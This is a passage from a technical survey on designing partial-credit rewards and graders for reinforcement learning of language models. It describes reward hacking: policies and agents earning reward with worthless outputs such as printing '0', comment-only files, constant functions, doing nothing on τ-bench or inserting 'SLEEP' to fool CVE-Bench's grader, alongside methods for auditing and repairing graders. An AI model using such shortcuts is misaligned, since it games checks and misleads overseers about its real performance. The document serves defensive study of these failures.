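About a quarter of failed programs printed nothing, in some cases only because the final print statement was missing. A binary reward scores that omission the same as a syntax error, and the 0.6 tier was meant to correct this. But a program consisting only of `print("0")` also earns the tier. The functional score makes up 60% of the total reward and a security check the other 40%. Printing "0" breaks no security rule, so the program earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76 out of 1.

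The results are hard to interpret. In a test on 20 prompts, the best variant wrote valid code 60% of the time, up from 45% after supervised fine-tuning alone, but its code passed at least one test on only one prompt. Two other variants fell to 15% and 25% valid code. Sijwali and Saha acknowledge that they had not yet compared partial credit with a binary reward.

Their follow-up, *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models* (2026), makes that comparison on 100 prompts. Binary reward alone left the model worse than it was after supervised fine-tuning. Partial credit from the start gave only 27% valid code. Training with the binary reward first and partial credit afterwards gave 63%, and the model passed at least one test on 9% of prompts. Passing one test is a low bar, since a program that always prints "YES" can do it on some problems. Still, the follow-up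 gives little support to the idea that either reward alone is enough for a model this small.

### Credit for passing some of the tests

Partial credit can also depend on real results. Programming problems usually come with many tests, so the reward can be the share of tests that a program passes. A program that only prints "0" would then earn little on most problems.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared a pass-rate reward with a binary one on three models, keeping everything else the same. With GRPO, their main model learned faster from the pass-rate reward at first, but ended up solving 40.9% of test problems on a single attempt, compared with 40.6% for the binary reward. With 16 attempts per problem, the binary reward did better, at 57.6% to 55.6%. Switching from the pass-rate reward to the binary one after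 the first third of training also gave a single-attempt score of 40.6%.

To find out why the extra signal helped so little, the researchers took 392 problems on which every sampled program had failed at least one test. They calculated the update that GRPO would make from those programs and found that it had almost no effect on the probability of a known correct solution.

In one problem, a program must compute, for each cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells modulo 12,345. One program multiplied everything together and divided by each cell in turn. This becomes too slow as the numbers grow, but the program still passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program used a more promising method but contained a logical error, and it passed fewer tests. Rewarding the pass rate therefore reinforced the approach that was too slow and discouraged the program that was easier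 to repair. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to classify the failures and found conflicts like this on 57.4% of the 392 problems.

A better-designed pass rate can do more than the plain one tested in *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Training with the plain pass rate produced a worse final model than training with a binary reward, even though the binary reward left 60% to 70% of groups with no training signal. With up to four attempts at each Codeforces problem, the model trained with the pass rate scored 29.41%, and the model trained with the binary reward scored 31.61%. The researchers attribute the difference to the number of easy tests. For 53% of the problems in one collection, the untrained model passed more than 90% of the tests over 80% of the time, so a program could beat its group's average by passing a few more easy tests.

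Their solution gives each test the weight

w = exp(−αρ) / (N + δ),

where ρ is the share of sampled programs that pass the test, N estimates how many tests have a similar ρ, α sets how strongly to favour hard tests, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a problem has nine similar easy tests and one hard one. A program that passes only the nine easy tests has a pass rate of 0.9, and one that passes the hard test and seven easy ones has 0.8. Dividing by N makes the nine easy tests count together about as much as the single hard one, even before α favours the hard test. The second program then scores about 1.8 and the first about 1.

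Together with a separate reward for passing every test, these weights raised the Codeforces score to 40.44%. Without partial credit, the method scored 34.68%, so partial credit accounts for about six of the nine points gained over the ordinary binary reward. The benefit was much smaller when the model had only one attempt per problem, averaging 1.26 points across six benchmarks.

### Code that compiles but repairs nothing

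Tests are not always available. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to repair software that would not compile. A compiler can confirm that the error has gone, but deleting the faulty code may also get rid of it. They therefore compared three rewards:

- **Compile-only:** 1 if the code compiles.
- **Binary:** 1 if the code compiles and a judge finds the repair equivalent to the developer's own.
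- **Layered:** 0.5 if the code only compiles, and 1 if the judge also accepts the repair.

With the compile-only reward, the share of code that compiled rose quickly and then fell back, and correct repairs did not become more common. The researchers take this as a sign that the policy had learned to take shortcuts instead of making real repairs.

Policies trained with the layered reward made correct repairs in 48.0% of 400 test cases, compared with 47.5% for the binary reward, a difference of two cases. The layered reward had a clearer advantage on other measures. For example, policies trained with it more often finished their repairs normally.

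This comparison can't show whether partial credit is necessary at the start of training, because the binary run began from a model already trained with the layered reward. The original model also repaired 38.5% of cases before any training. If all cases were equally hard, only about 2% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, so partial credit would have added little.

### When intermediate rewards cancel out

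Reinforcement learning has an older answer to the question of which intermediate rewards are safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add rewards along the way without changing which policy is best, provided that each has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the state before an action and s′ is the state after it. For a language model, the state is the text so far. The *potential* Φ gives each state a number, usually a guess at how promising it is, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. This technique, called *potential-based shaping*, leaves the best policy unchanged even if the guess is badly wrong.

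The reason is that the added rewards cancel. With γ = 1, their sum over a whole answer is

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every answer to a prompt starts from the same state, s₀, so the total can differ between answers only through the final state, sₙ. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that this is why the guarantee for tasks that end requires every final state to have zero potential.

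In the temperature example, suppose the potential is 0.2 once the answer contains "threshold". The policy earns 0.2 when it writes the word and loses 0.2 when the answer ends, so the word earns nothing overall. A mention tier also gives 0.2 but never subtracts it, so the theorem doesn't cover it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise points out that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which sequence of actions earns the most.

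This kind of shaping can't help ordinary GRPO with a weak policy. Shaping that satisfies the theorem adds the same amount to every answer's total reward. GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's mean, so eight failed answers still tie. Any intermediate reward that breaks the tie loses the guarantee.

Shaping can still be useful where training gives separate credit to each token or step. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes it as redistributing the learning signal within an answer without changing the final criterion. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for some learning methods, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how much reward each action will bring.

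The code-repair experiment used a related idea that the theorem does not cover. A judge scored each step of a repair, and Li and colleagues used the scores only to decide which steps the update should affect most. The scores did not change how answers ranked against one another. Correct repairs rose from 48.0% to 53.0%, and the average number of steps fell from 23.5 to 17.0.

A reward tier that the theorem doesn't cover doesn't necessarily change which policy is best, as the temperature example showed, but a small model may never get close to that policy.

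### Bonuses inside and outside the condition

Earlier experiments on all-or-nothing scoring seemed to conflict. Making medical criteria count only as a group removed the reward for naming an item, but Prime Intellect's hidden word spread faster when the visible task was all-or-nothing (38 steps, compared with 58 when the program averaged the checks). The results differ because the medical criteria themselves rewarded the words, while Prime Intellect's hidden word was rewarded separately from the visible task.

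In the medical rubrics, naming an item earned nothing unless the response also met the other conditions in the same group. Prime Intellect's program rewarded the hidden word whether or not the response passed its checks. When no response could pass, using the word was the only way to raise the reward.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Take a group of eight answers, two of which contain a rewarded word, and let

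reward = (1 − b) × task score + b × word bonus,

where the word bonus is 1 if the word appears. Assume that answers with the word do neither better nor worse on the task.

| Where the word counts | Task scores in the group | Average advantage of answers with the word |
|---|---|---|
| Inside an all-or-nothing condition | all 0 | 0 |
| Separate bonus, any b | all 0 | +1.73 |
| Separate bonus, b = 0.1 | vary, with a standard deviation of 0.1 | +0.75 |
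| Separate bonus, b = 0.01 | vary, with a standard deviation of 0.1 | +0.08 |

Shrinking the bonus doesn't help when the policy can't complete the task, as with the mention tier in the temperature example, but a small bonus has only a small effect when task scores vary. Partial credit for real progress can create that variation and so protect the policy from an unintended reward for vocabulary. A strict rule that gives unfinished work no credit can leave the policy exposed to that reward.

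If a domain word earns reward only when the task is finished, the policy has no incentive to write the word for its own sake. But a task the policy can't finish then produces no update, so the policy learns nothing from it.

### How good does an honest attempt have to be?

Whether a tier does harm depends on how real attempts compare with the cheapest output that earns it. Suppose the tier pays t and a worthless program, such as one that prints "0", always earns it. A real attempt succeeds with probability p and earns 1. If it fails, it still earns the tier with probability q. Real attempts then have the higher average reward when

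p + (1 − p)qt > t, or p > t(1 − q) / (1 − qt).

If half of the failed attempts earn the tier, a policy has to succeed more than 11% of the time to earn a higher average reward than it would by printing "0" at t = 0.2. That threshold rises to 43% at t = 0.6, the functional score for printed output in *SecureCodeRL*, and drops to zero if every failed attempt earns the tier. A tier for code that runs is therefore most harmful when it seems most useful, while the policy still writes a lot of code that crashes.

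A binary reward is better when the policy succeeds at least a few times during training and a worthless output could earn the proposed partial credit. The Fortran experiment suggests that a success rate of one in a thousand can be enough, given large groups and thousands of problems. Once successes are common, as in the code-repair experiment, partial credit helps or hurts much less, although weighting the tests carefully can still improve the result.

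Partial credit is easier to justify when the policy almost never succeeds and the partial-credit tier requires a skill that the policy lacks and the task needs, such as writing OCaml that compiles. Even then, the tier has to exclude programs that do nothing, and finished work has to earn a clearly higher reward.

The two small models that learned nothing in *Agnostics* would have been a good test of this, because they were trained with the binary reward on problems that were apparently too hard for them. But the researchers tried the 0.2 tier only on Qwen 3 4B, which could learn without it.

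## How to design and test validation tiers

A tier is safe when the easiest way to earn it is to make real progress on the task. Designers can aim for this when they write the tiers, but they need to check it by grading worthless outputs before training and reading the model's outputs during training.

### Rules for writing tiers

The evidence so far suggests six rules. Some rest on experiments, while others follow from how training works and nobody has tested them separately.

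| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| Use relevance to withhold credit, never to grant it | Reasoning. A good answer has to be relevant, but so are many worthless ones. |
| Make each tier require evidence that depends on the prompt's task | Experiment. A kernel-writing policy kept improving when its grader checked that a kernel ran, and stalled without the check. |
| Pay for a higher tier only if the lower ones hold | Reasoning. In the closest experiment, by Lv and colleagues, a strict rule of this kind did worse than a plain sum and a softer one did better. |
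| Join criteria that are worthless apart | Experiment. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping medical criteria removed the reward for merely naming an item. |
| Name the failures that void a tier | Partly experiment. ProRubric's failure clauses came with a penalty for needless tests, but also with other changes in wording. |
| Choose prompts that the policy can sometimes solve | Experiment. Lyu and colleagues saw policies exploit their judges only on hard problems, though the hard and easy problems came from different sources. |

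*Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), a blog post about extracting facts from military press releases, shows how the same kind of check can withhold credit or grant it. Its scoring program immediately returns 0 if the output is not valid JSON, a standard format for structured data. Valid JSON is therefore required for a score but adds nothing to it. Another function returns 1 if the province in the answer is one of Afghanistan's 34 provinces. If a designer adds that 1 to the total, a model that always writes "Kabul" gets it for every press release. The designer can avoid this by making the check a condition for getting credit for the right province, so that "Kabul" earns credit only when it is correct.

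*MetaRubric* uses relevance in the same way. A judge rates each answer from 0 to 1 for relevance, coherence and concision, and the program multiplies the rubric reward by (1 + Q)/2, where Q is the lowest rating. An off-topic answer can therefore lose up to half its reward, but being on topic earns nothing if the answer meets no criterion. The paper's experiments kept this factor in every version of the method, so they can't show how much it helps.

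The blog post also describes a case from Shopify's assistant Sidekick that shows why evidence should depend on the task. When asked for customers with the status "enabled", the model learned to search customer tags for that word instead of checking account status. Both filters contain the word "enabled", but running them on a small set of customers with a known answer would tell them apart.

Written criteria can require specific vocabulary. In Yang and colleagues' medical training data, one question asks at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion requires two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice each. Even a grader that applied this criterion perfectly would reward a model for repeating the terms. A criterion that gave credit only if the answer included both the injury's name and the age range would remove that reward.

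Choosing prompts of suitable difficulty takes some sampling. Lyu and colleagues, for example, used eight attempts per problem to separate hard problems from easy ones. Early in training, the judges that policies later exploited accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems, which gave each accepted response an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted 61% to 67% of responses to easy problems, which gave each accepted response an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. At a success rate of 25%, 90% of groups of eight responses contain at least one real success to compete with a shortcut. Problems that the policy always solves are no better than impossible ones. No experiment has established the best range of difficulty.

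### The temperature tiers, redesigned

The temperature task is to write a function that returns the longest run of days above a threshold. The original tiers give a reward of 0.2 for domain terms, 0.5 for code that runs and 1.0 for passing the tests. Rewarding the share of tests passed instead could still reward a function that doesn't do the task, because such a function can pass some of the tests. The following table lists six tests and, for each, the total number of days above the threshold, which is the answer to a different weather question.

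| Test | Temperatures | Threshold | Longest run | Days above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic 1 | 18, 31, 33, 34, 29, 32, 27 | 30 | 3 | 4 |
| Basic 2 | the same | 28 | 5 | 5 |
| Basic 3 | the same | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge: run reaches the end | 18, 31, 33, 29, 32, 34, 35 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| Edge: days equal to the threshold | 30, 31, 30, 32, 33, 30 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| Edge: empty list | none | 30 | 0 | 0 |

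A function that always returns 3 passes two of the six tests, and so does one that always returns 0. A function that counts hot days passes three. The best constant function passes every test with the most common answer, so if the lists came from a cool spring, `return 0` might pass nearly all of them.

The redesigned tiers pay

- 0.3 if the function passes every basic test;
- 1.0 if it also passes every edge test;
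- 0 otherwise.

The basic tests have three different answers, so a function that always returns the same number can't pass them all. Basic 1 has hot days on both sides of a cooler one, so the function that counts hot days fails too. Two genuine attempts with small bugs still earn 0.3. One doesn't check a run at the end of the list, and the other counts a day equal to the threshold as above it.

A policy could still memorize the answers to six fixed tests. The grading program should therefore generate new lists, compute the correct answers with a trusted solution, and redraw any basic set that a submission could pass by returning a constant or the number of hot days. The grader should test all the responses in a group on the same lists so that their rewards stay comparable.

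The next table scores five negative controls, followed by two real attempts. It assumes that any one of the listed terms earns the original 0.2 tier, and that each wrong function fails at least one of the original tests.

| Output | Original tiers | Share of the six tests passed | Redesigned tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list "temperature, threshold, streak" | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| The prompt restated | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
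| A comment-only file | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A correct function for counting hot days | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A function that always returns 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| A real attempt that misses a run at the end | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.3 |
| A correct function | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

If the only original test were the worked example, whose answer is 3, the constant would earn 1.0. The original tiers also give the near miss the same score as a file of comments. These scores follow from the tier definitions, and nobody has trained a policy on either set of tiers.

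### Worthless outputs that passed published benchmarks

Several well-known graders have failed controls this simple. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

τ-bench tests customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent succeeds if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks check whether the reply contains certain text from the database, so an agent can pass them by printing the entire database. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites,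 the judge accepted an empty reply when the expected answer was "N/A".

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader checked for this attack by searching the database's log for the command `SLEEP`, so an agent could pass by putting `SLEEP` anywhere in its query, even if the database never ran it. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

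They also warn against test inputs that don't affect the output. The function `relu` replaces negative numbers with zero, so a program that always returns zero would pass a test that uses only negative numbers.

Any designer can easily run a do-nothing test. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports that an agent which sends one fixed, uninformative reply and uses no tools passes 0 of its 397 tasks. This result doesn't rule out subtler shortcuts, such as the hot-day counter, which does a lot of work on the wrong problem.

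### Auditing a grader before training

Negative controls should cover every shortcut the designer can think of. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) requires scripted cheats to score 0 and repeated runs to agree. Its checks also include probing what the agent can reach and reading real episodes to compare them with their records.

For rubrics, Yu and colleagues describe how to write three kinds of bad answer to questions about images. The first looks like an attempt but avoids giving the final answer. The second is fluent and authoritative but off the question, for instance offering definitions or history where the prompt asks for a calculation. The third is confidently wrong. The second kind most resembles a vocabulary exploit, since it can use all of a field's terms without addressing the problem.

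A program can generate controls too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and damaged them in known ways, such as shuffling rows or filling a table with a constant, to make 780 wrong outputs. Of the 40 graders, 35 rejected every clearly wrong output. One of the other five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward to an output that was missing the locations of the optimum. A language model had searched the same tasks for shortcuts and beaten none of those five graders, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a grader is sound.

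When the designer isn't sure which outputs should fail, comparing two graders can help. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) runs a faulty verifier and a stricter one on the same outputs and records where they disagree. In one of its examples, a verifier accepts the first number in a response, so it could take the "1" in "Step 1" as the final answer.

Removing content from a good answer also shows whether a judge's credit depends on that content. For *MetaRubric*, GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion, removing everything the criterion required but leaving the generic statements. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. GPT-5.5 may have left some of the required content in place, but that is unlikely to explain most of these cases. When the edit removed generic statements instead, the judges still gave credit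 in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively.

### Change the task but keep the topic

A task-swap test checks whether a reward depends on the task by changing the task and rescoring the same answers. Any credit an answer keeps is for something the two tasks share. Suppose the designer changes the temperature prompt to ask for the number of hot days and updates the tests to match. Under the redesigned tiers, the streak function drops from 1.0 to 0 and the hot-day counter rises from 0 to 1.0. Under the original tiers, the streak function still earns 0.5 for running, and the list of domain terms earns 0.2 for either prompt.

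Some reward models barely use the task. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) removed the question from their input and found that the scores changed relatively little. This doesn't prove that they would accept an answer to the wrong question, since a worked solution often reveals what the question was. Replacing the question with a related one is a harder test.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) rescored responses under wrong prompts and under paraphrases of the right one. The paraphrases are a useful control because a sound score should not depend on how the prompt is worded. They also point out that adding the same amount to every score for one prompt leaves the ranking of its answers unchanged. GRPO uses only comparisons within a prompt, so a drop in score after a swap could come from the prompt alone and have no effect on training. A designer can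 avoid this by putting the swapped output in a group with real attempts at the new task and checking that its advantage is negative.

### Count the shortcuts

A shortcut that the grader accepts does harm only if the policy produces it, so the audit should also estimate exposure, which is the rate at which the policy produces the shortcut multiplied by the rate at which the grader accepts it. Lyu and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 250 problems, a total of 4,000, or about 5% of the responses in one of their training runs.

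If a shortcut appears in none of 4,000 responses, its true rate is probably below 0.075%. At 256 responses per step, that is at most 0.2 rewarded responses per step. Patterns took hold in the main runs at about two per step, but those runs lasted only 300 steps. If the formula for onset holds at such low rates, a shortcut rewarded 0.2 times per step could take hold after about 1,400 steps.

The count also goes out of date. In four of the six runs with two planted patterns, the policy first exploited the pattern that the judge accepted less often. In three of those four, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300, although that other pattern would initially have earned fewer than 1.5 rewards per step. Its higher acceptance rate gave it an advantage once the first pattern had become common. Repeating the count on later versions of the policy would help catch such a switch.

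### Repairing rubrics before training

Language models now write many training rubrics, and programs often check only the rubrics' structure. ProRubric's program, for example, confirms that every criterion belongs to exactly one group but doesn't check whether the rewritten descriptions are accurate or complete.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) measures how often generated rubrics reward the wrong answer. Each case has a certificate that limits what an answer can claim from the evidence. Rubrics from eleven generators rewarded an answer that broke these limits over an honest one in 8% to 26% of 150 cases. Rubrics written to follow the certificate made this error in none of 45 cases, although a true rate of up to about 6% could also produce that result. The researchers have not settled whether all their labels are correct.

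*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, an attack-and-repair method that has a model write such answers before training and then revises the rubric to catch them. A revision is kept only if it lowers the flawed response's score and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. The process stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Repair raised the average share of pairs ranked correctly across nine sets from 70.11% to 77.09% and hardly changed the number of criteria.

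The attacking model needed to write out the flawed responses. When it only described possible defects, average accuracy was 71.69%. On a set of difficult chat questions, the resulting untested repairs lowered accuracy from 74.67% to 69.08%, and the researchers suspect the repairs penalised valid answers. This supports grading actual negative controls rather than asking a model to criticise a rubric in the abstract.

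A weakness of the method, though, is that a repair only has to take away some of the flawed response's marks. The criteria have equal weights, so a response that fails one of five still gets 0.8. A designer could go further by giving no credit for any tier with a confirmed defect.

### Changing the rubric during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues randomly omit criteria during training, a method they call Rubric Dropout. At each step, all 16 answers to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, always at least three. To compare omission rates, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical prompts and averaged a stronger judge's scores over steps 400 to 600.

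| Share of criteria omitted | Stronger judge's score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 28.2 |
| About 20% | 28.7 |
| About 30% | 29.2 |
| About 40% | 28.5 |
| About 50% | 30.1 |
| About 60% | 27.7 |

At 60%, the remaining criteria may no longer cover everything that makes an answer good. These are single runs, so small differences mean little. For example, two medical runs with a 4-billion-parameter model scored 23.1 and 26.2, though both omitted about half of the criteria. The larger model's reported 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

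Randomly dropping criteria doesn't remove a reward for vocabulary. Omitting a share f of the criteria multiplies every answer's expected advantage by 1 − f, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so an answer that leads because of a domain term still leads on average. Dropout only adds noise, and it adds the most to answers that depend on a single criterion.

Duplicate criteria weaken even that effect. If three criteria reward the same phrase and each independently has a 50% chance of omission, all three drop out together only one time in eight. Block Dropout, a variant, omits similar criteria together, so the phrase earns nothing half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the reported comparisons, a difference that is again within the variation between runs.

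Randomly omitting criteria can also undo a careful design. In the chest pain example, the long answer wins whenever the program omits the criterion about advising the user to call an ambulance. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest exempting essential criteria from omission, but they have not tested this.

MetaRubric revises the criteria during training. It pairs each prompt with a counterfactual that changes one relevant fact, such as a patient's age from 40 to 60, and gives each version its own rubric. This builds a task swap into training, because when the right advice depends on age, an answer that ignores age can't satisfy both rubrics. For each criterion, the judge scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of these three scores sets the credit.

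After each stage of training, the program gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often, and a model proposes clearer wording for ambiguous criteria. For example, an answer that only says guidelines vary by region would meet "considers the patient's location" but not "asks for the patient's location". A revision is kept only if it brings the judge's verdicts on held-out answers closer to a reference panel's and a reviewer confirms that the requirement hasn't changed.

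| Training method for Qwen3-8B | HealthBench-Hard, accuracy criteria (%) | PubMedQA, right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.24 | 44.20 |
| GRPO, fixed rubric | 7.15 | 70.00 |
| Dr. GRPO, fixed rubric | 9.72 | 76.40 |
| MetaRubric | 10.34 | 76.80 |

PubMedQA's questions about medical research have definite answers, so its scores don't depend on a judge. MetaRubric clearly beat ordinary GRPO on both tests. But Dr. GRPO, which changes the training algorithm and not the rubric, came close to MetaRubric. Each figure comes from one run.

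A new copy of Qwen3-4B trained on the finished rubric alone scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, below ordinary GRPO with the original rubric (10.56) and the full method (13.02). The researchers suggest that the revisions help because they respond to the policy's current mistakes.

### Watching the run

The average reward can rise even though the policy has stopped doing the task. Suppose that early in training on the original temperature tiers, 50% of answers earn 0.2, 10% earn 0.5 and 2% earn 1.0. The average is 0.17, and finished functions supply 12% of it. Later, 95% earn 0.5 and the rest earn 0.2. The average has nearly tripled to 0.485, but finished functions supply none of it. Plotting the share of reward from each tier would reveal this. The calculation needs no second grader, but it assumes that the top tier correctly identifies finished functions.

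A held-out grader, which scores answers without affecting the reward, can also catch faults in the top tier. Yang, Guo and colleagues had a stronger judge from a different company grade test answers every 20 steps. They advise against giving much weight to the size of the gap between two judges, since one may be stricter. The better warning is one score falling while the other rises, because a constant difference in strictness can't cause that. For code, a separate set of tests could serve as the held-out grader.

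Someone still has to read the outputs. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits every one to three days during a large training run, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 attempts in 147 environments. The researchers found that when a large cluster of attempts had exactly the same score, a constant answer was usually earning it. Under the original temperature tiers, comment-only files would form such a cluster at 0.5. The researchers also reconstructed the policy's submissions from the three highest-scoring attempts in each environment and checked what those submissions did. High-scoring attempts are worth checking because training reinforces them most.

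Even a brief look at the answers can reveal problems. Late in Yang, Guo and colleagues' science run with the full rubric, every answer reached the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

### What stricter tiers cost

Every condition that blocks a shortcut can also reject good work. In the press-release data, 197 of 4,822 records spell the province of Paktia as "paktya", so an exact match would fail a model that used the usual spelling. Graders can also start rejecting good work without anyone editing them. Changes to live websites broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's measured success by 28 percentage points.

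Designers therefore need positive controls too, meaning correct outputs in varied styles that the grader must accept. For the temperature task, these could include a plain loop, a solution that uses a library function, and one with single-letter variable names. It also helps to read a sample of failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and separated real failures from grading errors, broken tasks and cases with too little evidence to tell. Designers should read some successes as well, because a sample of failures can't reveal work that the grader wrongly accepted.

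The methods also differ in how much extra computation they need. Rubric Dropout needs no extra calls to the judge. RubricArmor needs several rounds of model calls for every prompt, but only once, before training. MetaRubric requires three scores on each criterion throughout training, as well as the revisions between stages.

Stricter tiers also leave a weak policy with less to learn from. Suppose that 2% of its answers to the temperature prompt pass every test and another 4% pass only the basic ones. Under the redesigned tiers, 61% of groups of eight answers would receive no reward and produce no update, compared with 85% if only the top tier were rewarded. The original tiers would give most of those groups some signal, however misleading. Using groups of 32 would reduce the share without reward under the redesigned tiers to 14%, but would require sampling four times as many answers per prompt.

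Adding an easier tier takes less work, but it can let the shortcuts back in. A real attempt with one missing bracket still earns 0 under the redesigned tiers, and so does a function that passes two of the three basic tests. A reward of 0.1 for passing any two basic tests would give the policy more to learn from. A function that returns a constant couldn't earn that reward, but the function that counts hot days would.
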